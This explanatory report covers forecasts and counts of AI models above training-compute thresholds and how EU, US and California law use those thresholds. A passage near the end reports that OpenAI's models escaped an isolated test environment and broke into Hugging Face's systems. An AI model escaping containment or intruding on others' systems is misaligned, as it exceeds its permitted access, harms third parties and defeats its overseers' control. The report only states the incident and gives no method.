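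The projection undercounts models trained with far less compute than the largest runs. Epoch AI extrapolated from notable models with specific compute estimates, and only 84 of the at least 324 likely large-scale models in May 2025 met both criteria. Its method therefore captures about a quarter of the models above 10^23 FLOP. The undercount is small among the largest models, because they usually qualify as notable through their cost or performance alone.

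In the median scenario for 2030, however, the largest cluster could perform more than 10^29 FLOP in a single run, so a 10^26 model would be about as far behind the largest runs as a 10^23 model was in 2025. If the same fourfold undercount applied, the 235 notable models would correspond to more than 900 in total.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) a month before Epoch AI's projection. Their forecast uses the same database, but it starts with the total computing power available for AI and divides it among models of different sizes.

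They assume that total compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a forecast of chip supply and use, and 6.3-fold, the annual growth in total training compute in Epoch's data from 2017 to 2023. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, a choice they describe as subjective. They then assign 40 percent of total compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

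To divide the training compute, they use a regularity in the data from 2017 to 2023:

share of compute spent on models of size m or smaller = (m / M)^k

Here a model's size means its training compute, M is the size of the year's largest model, and k is between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest receive 90 percent of the compute, and those in the next tenfold band receive 9 percent. The formula fits 2023 well, since the shares that year were 90 and 8.6 percent. Kumar and Manning fill each band with randomly chosen models until the models use up the band's compute, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

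The table compares the two forecasts for models above 10^26 FLOP. It shows Epoch AI's figures for the start of a year as totals for the end of the previous year.

| End of year | Epoch AI, median scenario | Kumar and Manning, median | Kumar and Manning, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 7 | 3 to 11 |
| 2026 | 30 | 24 | 12 to 38 |
| 2027 | 80 | 47 | 27 to 81 |
| 2028 | not stated | 81 | 45 to 148 |
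| 2029 | 235 | not forecast | not forecast |

The two forecasts are close at first, but Epoch AI's is 70 percent higher by the end of 2027. In both, the number of models grows by more each year, but more slowly than exponentially. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval from 103 to 306.

The forecasts also cover a threshold that moves with the largest training run, counting new models that use at least a tenth of that run's compute. The median forecasts for 2025 to 2028 are 14 to 16 such models a year, with 90 percent intervals ranging from about 6 to 35.

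The steady median follows from the forecast's assumptions. In the middle of the assumed range, the largest run takes about 16 percent of the year's training compute, so the total is about 6.3 times the largest run. Models in the top band account for 90 percent of that total, or 5.7 times the largest run. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each uses on average 0.39 times as much compute as the largest, which gives about 15 models. This calculation doesn't use the growth rate, so the result is the same every year. The actual number varied more, with 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

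Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every observed value fell within the 90 percent interval. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but they had fitted the method to data from the same years. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 is a slightly better test, because they left that year out of the fit. Their method gives 23 and Epoch had found 24, but Kumar and Manning had set the size of the year's largest model to match the data.

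### The forecasts against the counts

The forecast for 10^25 FLOP was on track in mid-2025. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above that level and another 22 that it thought were probably below it but could not rule out. It had counted about two new models above that level a month during 2024, and at that pace the total would have reached about 45 by the end of 2025, matching Kumar and Manning's median. But the list online in November 2026 still has 33 models and omits Grok 4, released in July 2025, so it does not show whether the pace continued.

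The list contains only two models above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Adding Grok 4 brings the total to three. The forecasts for the end of 2025 were 7 and 10 models.

Missing estimates could explain much of this gap. Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. GPT-4.5's training may also have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, judging by its estimated cost. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 31 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to OpenAI and Google, which disclose little about several of their largest systems.

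There is also evidence that developers trained fewer very large models than the forecasters expected. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. One reason was a shortage of chips, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for a run of 10^27 FLOP. The run would have tied up those chips for months, and the company needed them for research and for serving users. Reasoning training also offered similar improvements at a much lower cost. Josh You did not expect another pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

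The yearly number of notable models is one of the main inputs to Epoch AI's projection. Epoch's median scenario assumes that the number with compute estimates grows by 18 percent a year, but the total number of notable models has fallen. Using Epoch's data as of February 2026, Stanford HAI counted 119 for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. Some of the decline is probably due to a delay in the data, since a model may take years to collect enough citations to qualify.

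The comparison is also complicated because Epoch AI's projection treats a base model and its reasoning versions as one model, while its list of models above 10^25 FLOP has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o. Counting product releases would therefore make the projection look more accurate than it was.

A few undisclosed models from OpenAI and Google would bring the 2025 count up to Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 7. Missing estimates are less likely to explain the gap for 2026. To reach the median forecasts of 24 or 30 models by the end of that year, developers would have had to train about 20 new ones above 10^26 FLOP in twelve months, and Anthropic has said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were below that level. Both medians are probably too high, although Kumar and Manning's lower bound of 12 remains plausible.

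## What the counts show about compute thresholds in law

The number of models above a given level of training compute also matters to lawmakers, because several legal texts set thresholds above which a duty or a presumption applies. The main thresholds are 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

| Threshold | Legal text | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
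| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines, for models that generate language, images or video | Basic duties for general-purpose models | In use, but not binding |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | Public safety disclosures | In force since January 2026 |

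### What each threshold triggers

Executive Order 14110, signed by President Joe Biden in October 2023, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the federal government, along with the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, presumably because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in later state bills to it.

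The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act gives no compute figure for defining these models, so the European Commission set one in guidelines of July 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

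The condition on output excludes some models that Epoch AI calls large-scale. AlphaGo Zero exceeded 10^23 FLOP, but it only plays Go. Even a text generator above the threshold can fall outside the rules if its developer trained it for a narrow task, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. A versatile model below 10^23 FLOP can still fall within the rules. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

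Epoch AI chose 10^23 FLOP fifteen months before the Commission did, but the shared figure is not evidence that one followed the other. Epoch AI describes it as the scale of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, while the Commission describes it as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. The Commission had also started from a lower figure, 10^22 FLOP, which an earlier working paper proposed, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). One example in the Commission's guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the original threshold but below the final one.

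The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Open-source models lose the exemptions available to them below the threshold. A provider can argue to the Commission that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission can designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk.

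Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by inspecting models, restricting their sale and fining providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the provision as of 27 July, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

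California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model". According to the National Law Review, this means a foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers that pass this threshold must publish a short transparency report. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

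New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most powerful models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, another Washington think tank. Illinois goes further than California by requiring outside evaluations. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) recommends setting baseline standards for all AI companies and giving the state power to shut down dangerous models. If the Legislature agrees, some duties may no longer depend on a compute threshold.

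### The models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and 22 uncertain cases, so the total could have been as high as 55. Some of the 22 had estimates whose error ranges crossed the threshold. Others had no estimate, but they ranked high enough on leaderboards, and their developers had enough chips, that they might have reached it.

Epoch AI's researchers graded nine of the 33 entries "high-precision", 14 "low-precision" and ten "speculative". Of the 25 models with a compute figure, nine are below 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so any of them could be under the European threshold if its figure is off by a factor of two. The list is good evidence that dozens of models had reached the threshold by 2025, but weaker evidence about the models closest to it.

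The researchers reviewed every recent release from seven companies with enough hardware for such large runs, including Google, Meta and ByteDance. For less familiar developers, they looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest system known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP. This method could miss a model that used that much compute but performed badly, although the legal presumption would still apply to it.

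The researchers found no image generators above 10^25 FLOP. Stable Diffusion 3 used less than 10^23, and some of the best image models came from companies that probably could not afford a run a hundred times larger. The three video generators on the list are Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Kling and Seedance, two competitors that also performed well, are among the 22 uncertain cases.

### Where Epoch's counting and the law differ

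Epoch AI's list covers the whole world, but the EU AI Act applies only to models on the EU market. A Chinese or Saudi model may be on the list without its developer having any duties under the Act. The list also includes models trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP, but a model must exceed that figure to meet the Act's threshold. Inflection-2, at 1.0 × 10^25, could fall on either side of the threshold.

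Fine-tuned versions cause a larger discrepancy. Many companies and hobbyists have adapted Llama 3.1 405B, but Epoch AI counts the original and all its variants as one model. It adopted this rule partly because it expected European regulators not to treat fine-tuned versions separately unless the fine-tuning significantly changed the risk.

The Commission later specified that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which by itself exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about a fifth of the pre-training compute, so an outside company that modified a model on that scale would not become a provider. As reasoning training grows, more modifications may exceed one third.

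Like Epoch AI, California adds the compute used for fine-tuning to a model's total, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation. Recital 111 of the European AI Act also counts synthetic data generation, which Epoch AI leaves out. If generating the data took a quarter as much compute as training, a model that Epoch AI put at 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP would have a European total of about 1.06 × 10^25 and pass the threshold.

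The choice of method can also move a model across a threshold. Another example in the Commission's guidelines is a one-billion-parameter model that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission converts this to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies a utilization of about 49 percent, high but realistic. By the rule of six, the model would need 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, about seven times the 15.6 trillion used for Llama 3.1 405B. With 15.6 trillion tokens, it would use only 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the Commission's threshold. Some of the chip time may have gone to other work, such as running a larger teacher model.

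The law may apply to secret models that Epoch AI cannot count. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. Under the Commission's interpretation, a model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service that it provides to others. In California, a developer's duties can begin when training starts. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, Anthropic published a chart on 4 December 2026 that included three unreleased models from August, September and November. Outsiders could not have counted them before then.

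### The dispute over fixed thresholds

As training runs grow, more models pass a fixed compute threshold each year, so a law meant for a handful of leading systems covers more and more ordinary ones. Algorithms are also improving, so developers can reach a given level of capability with less compute, and a dangerous model may stay below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to keep covering only the largest models, but lower it to keep covering every model above a given level of capability.

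The first problem is evident in Europe. In October 2024 Epoch AI wrote that only "a few" models were likely to have passed 10^25 FLOP, and its list grew to 33 the following year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens more were likely to follow within months. The presumption also becomes less accurate with time, because the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model just above 10^25 FLOP was trained with only a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4.

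The Act obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when technical progress makes it necessary. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to one by April. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exclude 23 of the 25 models for which Epoch AI's 2025 list has a compute figure.

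Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the main case for using compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More compute generally makes a model more capable, and therefore potentially more dangerous. Developers can calculate compute before training begins, and because large runs are expensive, a high threshold spares small companies and most academic researchers. Heim and Koessler consider compute an imprecise measure of risk, so they recommend it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The precautions for each model would then depend on tests of the model itself.

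In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) replies that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to work even as a filter. Hooker points out that small recent models outperform much larger old ones. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, for example, does better than Falcon-180B with about a fifth of the training compute. Developers can also improve a model after pre-training or let it think longer when answering. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 on difficult science questions took little extra training compute, so a compute threshold would barely have reflected it.

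Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that better algorithms also help the largest training runs, so the most dangerous new abilities should still appear first in models trained with a lot of compute. That is a good reason to watch large runs, but it doesn't justify ignoring smaller ones. The European law partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold, since a law without that power would miss any dangerous model trained with less compute.

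Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a 10^26 threshold. He argued that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but much lighter duties.

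Hooker proposes a threshold that changes as the field does. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would apply to a fairly steady number of models each year. However, a developer would need to know the size of its competitors' largest runs to tell whether its model was covered, and most companies keep that secret.

California's Department of Technology will have to weigh this trade-off. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the department's yearly review of the definitions as the way to deal with a threshold that covers more and more developers. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and any change will need the Legislature's approval. The criteria, reproduced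 in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

Compute does well on the first two criteria. Epoch AI's list is discouraging on the third, because its researchers could make high-precision estimates for only nine of 33 models. Regulators who can see a company's records are in a better position than the public. In Europe, providers must give the Commission, on request, documentation that includes the computing resources used for training.

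### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders had overestimated the compute needed to train the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that "pushed the frontier of capabilities", had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less. The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the online forum LessWrong.

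Anthropic says most of its 2026 releases fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, which is the strongest evidence so far that 10^26 FLOP is too high a threshold to cover every leading model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives McCandlish's explanation that many recent gains have come from better algorithms, and that progress may accelerate without much larger training runs as AI does more of the research. McCandlish still considers compute important, but wants policymakers to also look at models' capabilities and at how fast AI is speeding up research.

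Anthropic supported SB 53 with 10^26 FLOP as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, a threshold that critics in Europe call outdated. Anthropic's recommendation and the European criticism are compatible if a revenue test keeps small companies out. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although outsiders cannot check the efficiency claim.

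McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving an incident at Hugging Face outside the rules. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. KQED gives other reasons why California's law did not require a report. The law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. A lower threshold alone would therefore not have made the incident reportable.

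McCandlish's statement covers only "most" of the year's releases and gives no figures for individual models, so it doesn't contradict two guesses that some models were very large. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Claude Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov thought that the Mythos and Fable models had probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

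The statement also does not directly test Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, but it makes the part of the estimated range below 10^26 FLOP somewhat more plausible. If Anthropic could train leading models with less than 10^26 FLOP in 2026, it may have done so a year earlier too.

According to backslashN, the disclosure was bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a secret project might need less compute than the agreements' designers had assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require. If new methods make training three times as efficient, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 FLOP still takes 10^26 FLOP. Monitoring could still work, but it would have to cover smaller clusters.

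Some AI companies are considering a different measure for voluntary limits. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pause at agreed levels of pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, until they can monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But in Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone would therefore miss much of the improvement in reasoning models, and a compute threshold can miss it too.
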